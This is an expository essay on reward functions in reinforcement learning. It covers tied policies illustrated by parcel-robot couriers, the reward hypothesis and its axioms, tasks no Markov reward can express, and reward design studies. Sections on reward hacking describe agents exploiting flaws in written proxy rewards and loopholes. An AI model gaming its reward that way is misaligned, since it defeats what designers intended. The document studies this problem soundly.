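# Reward functions as approximate specifications: why policies that score equally on a reward can differ in risk and style

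## Rewards, policies and scores

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, calculated by a rule that a human designer usually writes. Engineers have used this method to train walking robots, game players and, more recently, language models. They mostly compare agents by the average total reward each collects over many runs. Two agents with the same average can still behave very differently. One may occasionally fail badly, or damage something its designer forgot to include in the rule.

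### States, actions and policies

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook describes learning as a loop between an agent and its environment. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, which usually includes a robot's own motors. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward and a new state.

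Their example is an office robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go home to recharge. Each can it collects gives a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. Formally, it gives the probability of each action in every state. "Search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a complete policy for the can collector. For harder problems, the policy is usually a neural network whose behavior depends on many numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts gradually.

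The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. Some versions also depend on the next state. Such a function is called a Markov reward because it depends only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give several reasons for focusing on Markov rewards. They are standard in the field, and they match the everyday idea of what a state of affairs is worth right now. Rewards that depend on the whole history are also hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length.

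Because of this restriction, anything about the past that should affect the reward has to be part of the state. Murphy (2025), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft told to shear a sheep for wool. One frame, or even two in a row, may not show whether the agent has done it, so the researchers who built the system computed the reward from a series of recent frames.

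### From rewards to a score

The return is the total reward from one run, which the literature also calls an episode. Designers often discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 timing makes no difference. In between, discounting favors getting rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, as Murphy calculates, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite when a task has no natural end. It is equivalent to assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each step.

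The same policy can earn different returns on different runs. The starting state may vary, the environment may contain chance events, and the policy itself may pick actions at random. The score averages over all of this:

J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)]

Here π is the policy, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, the sum is over the steps of one run, and E is the expected value, the average over all possible runs weighted by probability. Nobody can calculate J(π) exactly for a robot of any complexity. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) describes the common practice of running the finished policy around 200 times and reporting the mean return.

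Policies with the same expected return, J(π), are tied. A problem may have several optimal policies, all tied, and an algorithm whose only objective is J(π) has no basis for choosing among them.

### The intended task, the task metric and the training reward

It helps to distinguish the intended task, the task metric and the training reward, because people often speak as if the reward were the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that use language models to write reward functions, gives an example. The intended task is for a robot arm to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The task metric is the share of attempts that end in a successful hold, so eight successes in ten give 0.8. The training reward is the sum of three terms, for reaching the cube, lifting it and keeping it up.

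The same example includes a human rating of how natural the movement looks. A rater gives 2 out of 5 to an arm that jerks repeatedly but holds the cube for the full two seconds, which the metric counts as a complete success. If the designer minds the jerking, part of the intended task is missing from both the metric and the reward.

Booth, Knox and colleagues explain in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that a metric such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise is sparse. An agent that hasn't learned anything yet rarely succeeds, so it rarely receives a signal to learn from. Designers therefore tend to train on a dense reward instead, which gives credit for partial progress. Each run then has both a value on the metric and a return, and a run with a high return can still score poorly on the metric.

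The reward and the task metric often failed to match in an experiment that Booth and colleagues ran with 30 people who had research or advanced course experience in reinforcement learning. The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The metric was the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent was not hungry. Participants wrote a reward by assigning a value to each combination of hunger and thirst. One chose 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1.0 for both. Each value seems reasonable on its own, but the agent maximizes their sum over time, and the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, earning 0.3 a step without ever eating. Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed the task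 in at least one arrangement of the food and water.

The designer chooses the metric. A designer might reasonably want a self-driving car to *drive smoothly*. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) suggest asking why that matters until a more basic objective emerges, in this case to minimize passenger discomfort. No sensor measures discomfort, so the designer needs a stand-in, perhaps a satisfaction score from the passenger. For collisions, the stand-in might be peak acceleration. Another designer could reasonably pick other measures, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that different metrics typically rank policies differently.

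Since no formula contains the intended task, it has to be described another way. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can communicate it to a learning agent, Bob, only through rewards. One of their proposals is to treat the task as an ordering of policies, in which Alice ranks some above others and may have no opinion about the rest. An ordering captures more than a goal does. In a grid with an exit and a fire, the goal "reach the exit as fast as possible" identifies the best behavior but doesn't rank walking into the fire against standing still, though Alice surely prefers one to the other.

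On this account, the reward function is Alice's attempt to put her ordering into numbers. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) goes further and treats the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. This seems right. If a designer was thinking of dry roads when she wrote a reward, it is decent evidence of what she wants on dry roads, but much weaker evidence of what she wants on ice.

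### Four couriers with a score of 10

Suppose a company trains a small wheeled robot to carry parcels across a park to an office. Each run is one delivery. The robot receives a reward only when the parcel arrives, equal to 15 points minus half a point for each minute of the trip. If the parcel never arrives, the reward for the run is zero. The state has to include a clock to make this reward Markov, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Training has produced four policies.

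| Policy | Behavior | Return on each run | Score | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Takes the path, 10 minutes | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| B | Takes a steep shortcut, 5 minutes, and tips over on one run in five | 12.5 on four runs in five, 0 on the fifth | 10 | 80% |
| C | Follows A's route but drives through the flower beds along it, 10 minutes | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| D | Drives like A, but often fails after a slight change to its parameters | 10 | 10 | 100% |

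B's average is 0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 10, so all four policies are tied.

A and B have the same average return, but B is riskier because its returns are more spread out and include complete failures. Flageat and colleagues describe a similar pair of breakfast-cooking robots with equal expected return. One makes a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise, while the other is reliably a bit less good. They think most users would choose the reliable one. For parcels, the choice presumably depends on what is inside. A pharmacy would want A, while a shop that can cheaply resend a lost T-shirt might be happy with B's speed. Risk measures can quantify the spread, but somebody still has to decide how much it matters.

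Changing the scoring method can also break the tie between A and B. If the company discounts points by a factor of 0.99 per minute, A's score falls to about 9.04 and B's only to about 9.51, because B's points arrive sooner. If it instead scores by the share of parcels delivered, A leads by 100% to 80%. A, C and D stay tied under both changes.

C differs from A in style. The two policies earn the same return on every run because the designer's reward function has no term for flower beds, so even a full record of returns would not distinguish them. Someone has to look at the park, or at a log of where the robot drove, to find the difference. The company can then subtract, say, 5 points from any run that damages a bed, which lowers C's score to 5.

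It is not obvious whether such a term belongs in a reward. Sutton and Barto advise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that a reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. Yet the same chapter suggests a small penalty for jerky motion in a robot arm that moves objects from place to place. Keeping flower beds intact could count as part of what the company wants or as part of how the job is done. If the city will fine the company for crushed tulips, it is clearly part of what the company wants. Simulated robots can stray much further than C does. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes two simple scripts that made a humanoid hop facing backward or rock in place. These scripts earned about as much reward on walking and crawling tasks as learned policies that had scored well.

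D differs from A in stability, and watching the robot may not reveal this, because A and D could take the same action in every state they meet and leave identical tracks across the park. They differ in how policies with nearly the same parameters behave. This matters when the company trains the robot a little more or rounds its parameters to fit a cheaper chip. The company can check stability by adding small random noise to the parameters, running the altered policy, and averaging the returns over many such alterations. Flageat and colleagues include this kind of noise among the uncertainties they test. D's average would fall well below 10, while A's would stay close to 10 if A is as stable as it looks. D's original score J(π) is still correct for the unaltered policy, but it doesn't measure the altered policies, which have lower scores of their own.

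## The case for treating reward as ground truth

The reward hypothesis holds that a reward function can stand for a goal. Richard Sutton wrote in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why the hypothesis matters, using the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy was right, and if pursuing a goal always amounts to maximizing some reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

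The hypothesis fits the textbook advice to reward what the agent should achieve, not how it should achieve it. A chess program, for example, should earn reward only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the center. If captures also earned reward, the program might learn to take pieces even when that loses the game.

The hypothesis and the advice suggest a division of labor in which a designer states the goal as a reward and an algorithm works out how to reach it. In research, the reward and the algorithm often come from different people. Someone with a new algorithm typically trains it on a benchmark with a reward somebody else wrote, leaves that reward unchanged, and reports the mean return beside those of older algorithms. The algorithm with the highest mean is ranked best. This lets researchers compare algorithms on the same terms without arguing about taste. Markov rewards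 are also convenient to compute with. As Abel and Ho (2026) note in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, they suit dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, and so they fit a wide variety of existing algorithms.

### An argument in three steps

To treat reward as ground truth is to let the score settle which policy is better. For tied policies, the reasoning goes like this:

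1. Some reward function represents the designer's goal. It gives one policy a higher score than another exactly when the designer prefers it, and equal scores exactly when the designer is indifferent.
2. The reward function the designer wrote down is that one, or orders policies in the same way.
3. Tied policies are therefore equally good by the designer's own standards.

If two policies tie under the written reward, and that reward orders policies as the designer does, it follows that the designer is indifferent between them. Courier C, the parcel robot that drives through flower beds, tied with the careful courier A because the written reward did not match the company's ordering. A suitable reward existed, but the company wrote one with no penalty for crushed flowers.

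If no reward represents the goal, every reward the designer could write ranks at least one pair of policies incorrectly. The error might involve policies with different scores, so two policies with equal scores could still be equally good, but the equal scores alone would give no reason to think so.

### When a suitable reward exists

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what conditions a goal must meet for the first premise to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the sequence of observations and actions in a run. Because chance plays a part, the preferences also cover gambles, such as a 50% chance of one history and a 50% chance of another. A designer prefers one policy to another if, from some time onward, she always prefers the histories the first has produced so far to those the second has produced. The environment limits which histories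 can happen but is not part of the goal.

Bowling and colleagues then list five conditions, or axioms, on these preferences and illustrate several of them with fruit and chocolate. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana meets this requirement, but someone who cannot compare them does not.

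Transitivity rules out cycles. If you like apples at least as much as bananas, and bananas at least as much as chocolate, you must like apples at least as much as chocolate.

Independence is about gambles that share an outcome. Imagine two coins with the same chance of landing heads. One pays an apple on heads and the other a banana, and both pay chocolate on tails. If you prefer apples to bananas, independence requires you to prefer the apple coin, even if heads is very unlikely.

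Suppose you rank an apple first, a banana second and chocolate last. Continuity requires that, for some probability of heads, you would regard a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails as exactly as good as a banana.

Bowling and colleagues add a condition of their own, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step before two different futures must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step t but not on the futures. Suppose a good delivery is worth 10 to the parcel company and a poor one 4, and the robot first has to wait at a gate. If γ(t) for the wait is 0.9, the gap of 6 shrinks to 5.4, and the gap between any other two deliveries shrinks by the same proportion.

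If γ(t) is 1, the company must be indifferent between two bets on a fair coin. In the first, heads brings the wait and then the good delivery, while tails brings the poor delivery at once. In the second, heads brings the good delivery at once, while tails brings the wait and then the poor delivery. Both bets give the same chances of the wait, the good delivery and the poor delivery, and the company may not care which delivery follows the wait.

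A goal violates this axiom if an earlier step reverses a later preference. For example, suppose a robot should water an office plant once a day but cannot sense whether the soil is wet. Its owner wants it to water the plant in the afternoon if it skipped the morning watering, and to leave the plant alone otherwise. No factor between 0 and 1 can turn a preference for watering into a preference against it.

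The *Markov Reward Theorem* states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here t·h is the step t followed by the history h, and u gives the value of a history. The empty history has value 0. The designer likes one gamble at least as much as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high.

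The proof that the axioms are sufficient starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that the first four guarantee a value function u whose average ranks every gamble correctly. The difference in value between a history h and the empty history is u(h). Putting t in front of both changes the difference to u(t·h) − u(t), which temporal γ-indifference requires to equal γ(t)u(h). Calling u(t) the reward for step t gives the formula.

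Without the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, the designer could still reward the agent at each step for the amount by which that step raised the value of the whole history. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and computing it may require a complete memory of the run. The axiom makes it possible to base the reward on the current step alone.

The theorem allows the discount to vary from step to step, whereas the usual score J(π) uses a single γ. Another version of the theorem covers a designer who observes more than the agent does, so the company could base a reward on flower beds that the robot's sensors miss.

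However, Bowling and colleagues' assumptions require the company to rank two policies equally if they produce identical histories. Courier D takes the same actions as A but often fails after a slight change to its parameters. The company has an obvious reason to prefer A, but under these assumptions it can do so only if it counts what happens to each robot after such a change as part of the outcome.

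### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Two years earlier, Abel and colleagues had instead looked for clear tasks that no Markov reward could express. In their thought experiment, a designer named Alice can define a task in three ways. She can divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, rank policies while leaving some pairs unranked, or rank trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in a run of fixed length. By ranking trajectories, she could ask for a safe arrival at the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, at a halfway point within twenty.

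"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" shows that no Markov reward can capture certain sets of acceptable policies. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the acceptable policies are always north, always south, always east and always west. To make only these four optimal, a reward would have to make a step east in one cell worth taking only if the policy also goes east in the other cells. A Markov reward can't do that, because it gives the same reward for a step whatever the policy does elsewhere.

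A smaller example of theirs has two states and two actions, and asks the agent to use each action in exactly one state. Picture a robot that passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Alice wants one press of each color. Write x for the rewards in the first room and y for those in the second, after any discounting. The four possible runs earn:

| First room | Second room | Return | What Alice wants? |
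|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | x_red + y_blue | Yes |
| Blue | Red | x_blue + y_red | Yes |
| Red | Red | x_red + y_red | No |
| Blue | Blue | x_blue + y_blue | No |

The two good runs have the same total return as the two bad runs, so the good runs can't both beat both bad ones, as Alice's ranking of trajectories requires. A ranking of policies can fail with just two comparisons. If Alice puts red-then-blue above red-then-red, y_blue must be larger than y_red, but if she also puts blue-then-red above blue-then-blue, y_red must be larger than y_blue, which is a contradiction.

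Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to temporal γ-indifference, since the better button in the second room depends on the first press. Recording the first press in the state solves the problem because the second room can then have separate rewards for each case. However, the designer has to know in advance what to record.

In a variant of the example, Alice accepts every policy except choosing blue in both rooms, and she thinks the other three are equally good. For those three to tie, red and blue must earn the same reward in each room, but then the policy she rejects ties with them too. She can make it score lower than the others by giving blue a lower reward than red in both rooms, but then the three acceptable policies no longer tie. So she must either give the rejected policy the same score as the three she accepts, or rank policies she considers equal.

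It is harder to judge how common such tasks are. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, using small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people don't choose their tasks at random, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a real designer would face a task with no suitable reward.

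The same work gives Alice an efficient algorithm that takes a task and a fully described finite environment and either constructs a reward that expresses the task or reports that none exists. The algorithm solves a set of linear inequalities, since a policy's score is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state and action, with weights that depend on how often the policy visits them. Alice needs to know where Bob, the learning agent, will be working, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

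### Objections to the axioms

Bowling and colleagues said their theorem neither confirms nor refutes the reward hypothesis. A year later, one of them, David Abel, co-wrote *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024). He and his coauthors accept the theorem but ask whether it is always appropriate to force a goal to obey its axioms. They object mainly to the completeness and independence axioms.

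Completeness is the assumption that any two options can be ranked or are equally good. One argument against it draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. In the same way, there may be no overall ranking of happiness and justice, or of a walk on the beach and breakfast. Calling this indifference doesn't help much. If a planner were indifferent between a fairer bus timetable and a faster one, making the faster one a few seconds faster should make the planner prefer it, and often it wouldn't.

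The best defense of completeness is practical. A robot facing two options has to do something, and a designer who declines to rank them leaves the choice to the training process. She can still use a reward if her ranking is incomplete. In the 2021 framework, Alice may leave pairs of policies unranked, and a reward expresses her task if it matches the comparisons she made. The reward will also put the other pairs in some order, but this doesn't contradict her because she has no opinion about them.

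I think this argument justifies using rewards, but it doesn't justify concluding from equal scores that Alice considers two policies equally good. She may have no view on how they compare.

Independence conflicts with choices that many people find natural. The best-known example is from the economist Maurice Allais. Offered either $1 million for certain or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain million. Offered either an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people take the chance of $5 million. The two choices differ only in what happens in an 89% share of cases, where both options pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, an outcome that both options share should not affect which one people prefer.

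*Three Dogmas* argues that the independence axiom excludes goals that are sensitive to risk. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that no scalar Markov reward can express certain risk-averse, multi-objective and modal tasks. Modal tasks depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does.

Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them. People who choose as Allais described may be making a mistake. This reply is less convincing for goals with a constraint, which nobody adopts by mistake. Suppose the parcel company wants the highest score it can get with at least 90% of parcels delivered, and courier B's shortcut takes only two and a half minutes. B then earns 13.75 points on the 80% of runs that succeed and nothing on the rest, for an average score of 11. The company prefers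 A, which scores 10 and delivers every parcel. But if a fair coin decides each morning between A's path and B's shortcut, the average score is 10.5 and exactly 90% of parcels arrive. The company prefers this mixture to using A every day, which violates independence.

Bowling and colleagues defend the independence axiom by pointing to a weaker principle that follows from it, *sequential consistency*, which they find much harder to reject. Under this principle, the best way to continue after an event should not change once the event is certain. The company's goal violates this as well. Before the coin lands, the plan is for the robot to take the shortcut on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, the shortcut gives an 80% chance of delivery, which is below the limit, so the company would rather the robot took the path.

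The defense is persuasive for a single delivery. It is weaker if the company has promised its customers a 90% delivery rate over the year, because that promise covers all the mornings together, including those when the coin landed the other way. The company then has a good reason to judge the shortcut as part of the whole plan.

*Three Dogmas* doesn't call for abandoning the reward hypothesis. Abel and colleagues concede that it hardly deserves to be called a "dogma", given how much successful research grew out of it. They want designers to know what they give up by writing a scalar reward, and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, such as constraints and logical formulas. They add that preferences are only one more way to describe goals.

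### A reply from evolution

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) think biology offers a way past the debate over whether to use one objective or many. In natural selection, the only test is survival to reproductive age. Organisms that pass it can fly, see and hear, as though someone had optimized each ability separately. They argue that one minimal criterion can serve many objectives, provided that the search keeps producing novelty. They draw on algorithms that keep a varied archive of candidates and let each compete only with others of its own type.

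They also raise the question of where rewards come from, which the theorem does not address. In artificial systems, rewards ultimately come from an engineer's design decisions, while in animals they usually come from evolution.

The analogy shows that a simple test can produce complex abilities, but it gives little support to the idea that equal scores mean equal worth. A survival test separates candidates that pass from those that fail, without ranking the ones that pass. Bats and owls both pass, but someone choosing between them would still find many differences.

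In a revised version of the paper, Hamidi and Deacon side more openly with the critics. They argue that completeness fails because evolution produces equally viable options in different niches, with no single ordering among them. They also argue that independence fails because an animal with several objectives changes its preferences with its context and internal state. The point about independence needs more support, because an animal that prefers food when hungry and water when thirsty may have stable preferences, as long as hunger and thirst count as part of the outcome.

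### Why a suitable reward may not be the written one

Even if every objection to the axioms fails and a suitable reward exists for any goal a designer could have, the second premise would still be open, because the reward a designer writes may not be the suitable one.

Abel and Ho compare a reward function to the syntax of a language and the designer's preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function represents, and two functions with different numbers can mean the same thing. On this view, the preferences are the ground truth and the reward is a way of writing them down. Even if reward functions can express every goal correctly, a designer can still write one that expresses the wrong goal.

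Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm for building the right reward, but it needs the designer's preferences as input. It sorts short histories from worst to best, then scores each one by finding the odds at which the designer would find a gamble between the best and the worst equally attractive. The number of operations grows only slightly faster than the number of possible observation-action pairs. This would be easy for the can-collecting robot, which has two battery levels and three actions. But a camera with just 100 black-or-white pixels can produce 2^100 (about 10^30) different images, and no designer can answer questions about all of them. In practice, designers write a short formula and hope it matches their preferences, and they often get it wrong even on a small grid.

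Checking the axioms doesn't reveal the error either, because the theorem's converse also holds. Any Markov reward with discounts between 0 and 1 generates preferences that satisfy all five axioms, whether or not they are the designer's. This includes the parcel company's rule of 15 points minus half a point per minute, which gives the same score to the courier that avoids the flower beds and the one that drives through them.

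## How a written reward departs from the intended task

A reward has a missing ranking when it gives two policies the same score even though one does the intended task better, as with the careful courier and the one that crushes the flowers. It has a wrong ranking when the worse policy gets the higher score. The company's reward would have a wrong ranking if steering around the beds took 12 seconds longer, because the careful courier would then score 9.9 and the other 10.

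Designers can almost never write a reward that misses some rankings between policies but gets none wrong. They might hope to, because a missing ranking seems the milder fault. It doesn't push training toward either policy, whereas a wrong ranking pushes further training toward the worse one.

### Hackable rewards and simplifications

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, assume that a true reward represents the designer's preferences exactly, while the agent trains on a different, written reward, often called a proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

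J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_written(π) > J_written(π′)

A single wrong ranking anywhere in the set is enough. Missing rankings alone don't make a pair hackable.

A written reward is a *simplification* of the true reward if it turns at least one of the designer's strict preferences into a tie, reverses none of them, and keeps every existing tie.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate both ideas with a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and receives a reward equal to the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

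| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Written values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Missing rankings only |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Wrong ranking: the attic alone beats the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Missing rankings only |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Wrong ranking: the attic and bedroom together beat the kitchen alone |

The third row is a simplification, but the first is not. The designer values cleaning the attic and bedroom exactly as much as cleaning the attic and kitchen, yet cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher under the written values.

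Roughly, omissions are harmless here if everything left out, taken together, matters no more than any single thing included. This is hard to apply because a designer who has forgotten about the flower beds can't weigh them against the delivery time.

### How a tie becomes a wrong ranking

The first and third rows are safe only for a robot that always cleans the same rooms. If the robot may also act at random, both produce wrong rankings.

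In the third row, cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen both score 1 under the written reward, but their true values are 1 and 2. If the kitchen robot does nothing on one day in ten, its written score drops to 0.9 and its true value to 1.8. The attic robot now has the higher written score, although the kitchen robot still has the higher true value.

The general argument has four steps:

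1. Policies A and B tie under the written reward, but A is truly better by some margin d.
2. Take a third policy, C, with a different written score. One exists unless the written reward ties every policy.
3. If C has a lower written score, let A follow C on a small share ε of its runs, which puts A's written score below B's. If C has a higher written score, let B follow C on a small share of its runs instead, which puts B's above A's.
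4. This changes the true score of the altered policy by ε times the true gap between it and C. If ε is small enough, the change is less than d, so A is still truly better while B has the higher written score.

The same argument, with the two rewards swapped, covers a written reward that separates policies the designer considers equal. So if all random policies are allowed and the designer is not indifferent between all policies, a written reward avoids wrong rankings only if it orders every policy exactly as the true reward does or ties them all.

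A policy that follows C on some runs needs memory of which kind of run it is on, whereas an ordinary policy chooses actions from the current state alone. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for ordinary policies. If a policy gives every action some probability in every state, small changes to those probabilities can shift the time it spends on each state and action in every direction the environment permits. Unless the two rewards order policies identically, one of those shifts raises the written score and lowers the true one. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this, because that set still has room for such small shifts.

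On a small finite set, the argument can fail at the third step because the mixed policy may not belong to the set. A company choosing between only two finished couriers can have a tie without a wrong ranking. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set containing at least two policies that spend their time differently, there is a written reward that doesn't tie all the policies and orders them differently from the true reward, but reverses none of the true reward's preferences. If the true reward prefers any policy in the set to another, they find such a written reward by gradually changing the true reward until the first strict preference becomes a tie.

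Joar Skalse's Alignment Forum summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives this exception little weight because a reward built this way can be almost the same as the true one. Training also rarely involves a small, fixed set of policies. A neural network's parameters can change by tiny amounts, so a training run moves through a huge number of slightly different policies, and some of them may turn a harmless tie into a wrong ranking.

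Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is strict, because it counts a reversal even if the loss is tiny or training would never reach the policies involved. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues as evidence that the problem arises in practice. Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote flawed rewards for several environments and found that training on them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

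A written reward that is wrong in only a few places can still produce a policy that does poorly on the intended task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes three small, randomly generated environments in which the written reward matched the true one except for a bonus on three combinations of state and action. The policies that were optimal under these written rewards ranked at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles of true return. The researchers chose the bonuses to cause failure, so these results don't indicate how often such failures occur.

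### How experts write rewards

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the previous year. Of these, 22 had refined their rewards by trial and error, and 18 had judged them by watching the agent after training. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it.

To study the consequences, they used Hungry Thirsty, the grid with food and water described earlier. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink, and walls block some moves. A meal prevents hunger for only one step, and at each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A good agent therefore eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and goes back to the food.

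Booth and colleagues tried nine values between −1 and 1 for each of the four numbers that make up a reward, and discarded rewards that obviously favored staying at the water. This left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each and ranked the reward functions by the task metric, the total number of steps without hunger during training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and repeated the training and ranking.

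Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, and is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, gave 0.11. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

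The ranking of rewards also varied with the algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested 107 rewards with four algorithms, and the rank correlation (tau) was above 0.2 for only one of the six pairs of algorithms.

These totals include the steps agents took while still learning, so a low tau shows that a reward can suit one algorithm and hold back another, but it doesn't show that the reward describes the wrong task. This is a problem for benchmarks, where researchers rank algorithms on a reward that somebody may have tuned for an older algorithm. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an adjustable setting that helps a particular algorithm learn.

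In a study of 30 experts, each participant had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The available algorithms could all learn from the task metric itself, yet 97% of participants added other rewards to guide the agent. They tried about four reward functions each.

Many of the submitted rewards worked only in easy layouts. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards had an optimal policy that scored as well on the metric as an agent trained directly on it would. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, and the other 16 (53%) are the failures mentioned earlier.

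One participant's reward function gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being neither, and −0.05 for being both. This works if the food is three steps from the water but fails if it is nine steps away. In a rough calculation for the nine-step case, an agent that reaches the food can eat for about ten steps before getting thirsty, which earns 0.5 a step more than waiting at the water, or about 5 in total. It then walks back hungry and thirsty, which earns 0.55 a step less than waiting and loses about 5 over the nine steps. The gain and loss roughly cancel, but the agent gets thirsty before reaching the food on about six trips in ten, so it does better to stay at the water.

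Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a participant fits the reward too closely to one algorithm or its settings. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that clearly beat the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, training on one participant's discarded reward produced about 138,000 steps without hunger, compared with about 1,000 for the submitted reward.

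The 68% figure comes from a fairly generous test. A discarded reward counted as better if it gained 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of four steps per 200-step episode, and it had several chances to do so. The 53% figure is more troubling because those rewards had the wrong optimal policy, a flaw that doesn't depend on how well any algorithm learns.

The main cause was that participants tended to judge one step at a time. Most (83%) chose reward values by ranking the four conditions from best to worst. Learning algorithms add up these values over a whole run, which only 30% of participants mentioned. One of that 30% warned that an agent might "accumulate positive rewards at the water" if being hungry but not thirsty earned a positive reward, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that condition.

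In the usual weighted sum of objectives, doing very well on one objective can make up for failing at another. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, try to remove some of the guesswork from reward design by having designers state their priorities as logical formulas. Their method then combines the long-run success on each objective using an average that gives extra weight to whichever objective is doing worst.

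### Checking a reward against preferences

A designer who struggles to choose four numbers may find it easier to say which of two runs she prefers. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such comparisons to calculate a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

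P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number that the reward ranks wrongly, in the opposite order to the person. X is the number of pairs that the person ranks but the reward ties, and Y is the number that the reward ranks but the person ties. The formula is a version of Kendall's tau, so it also runs from −1 to 1.

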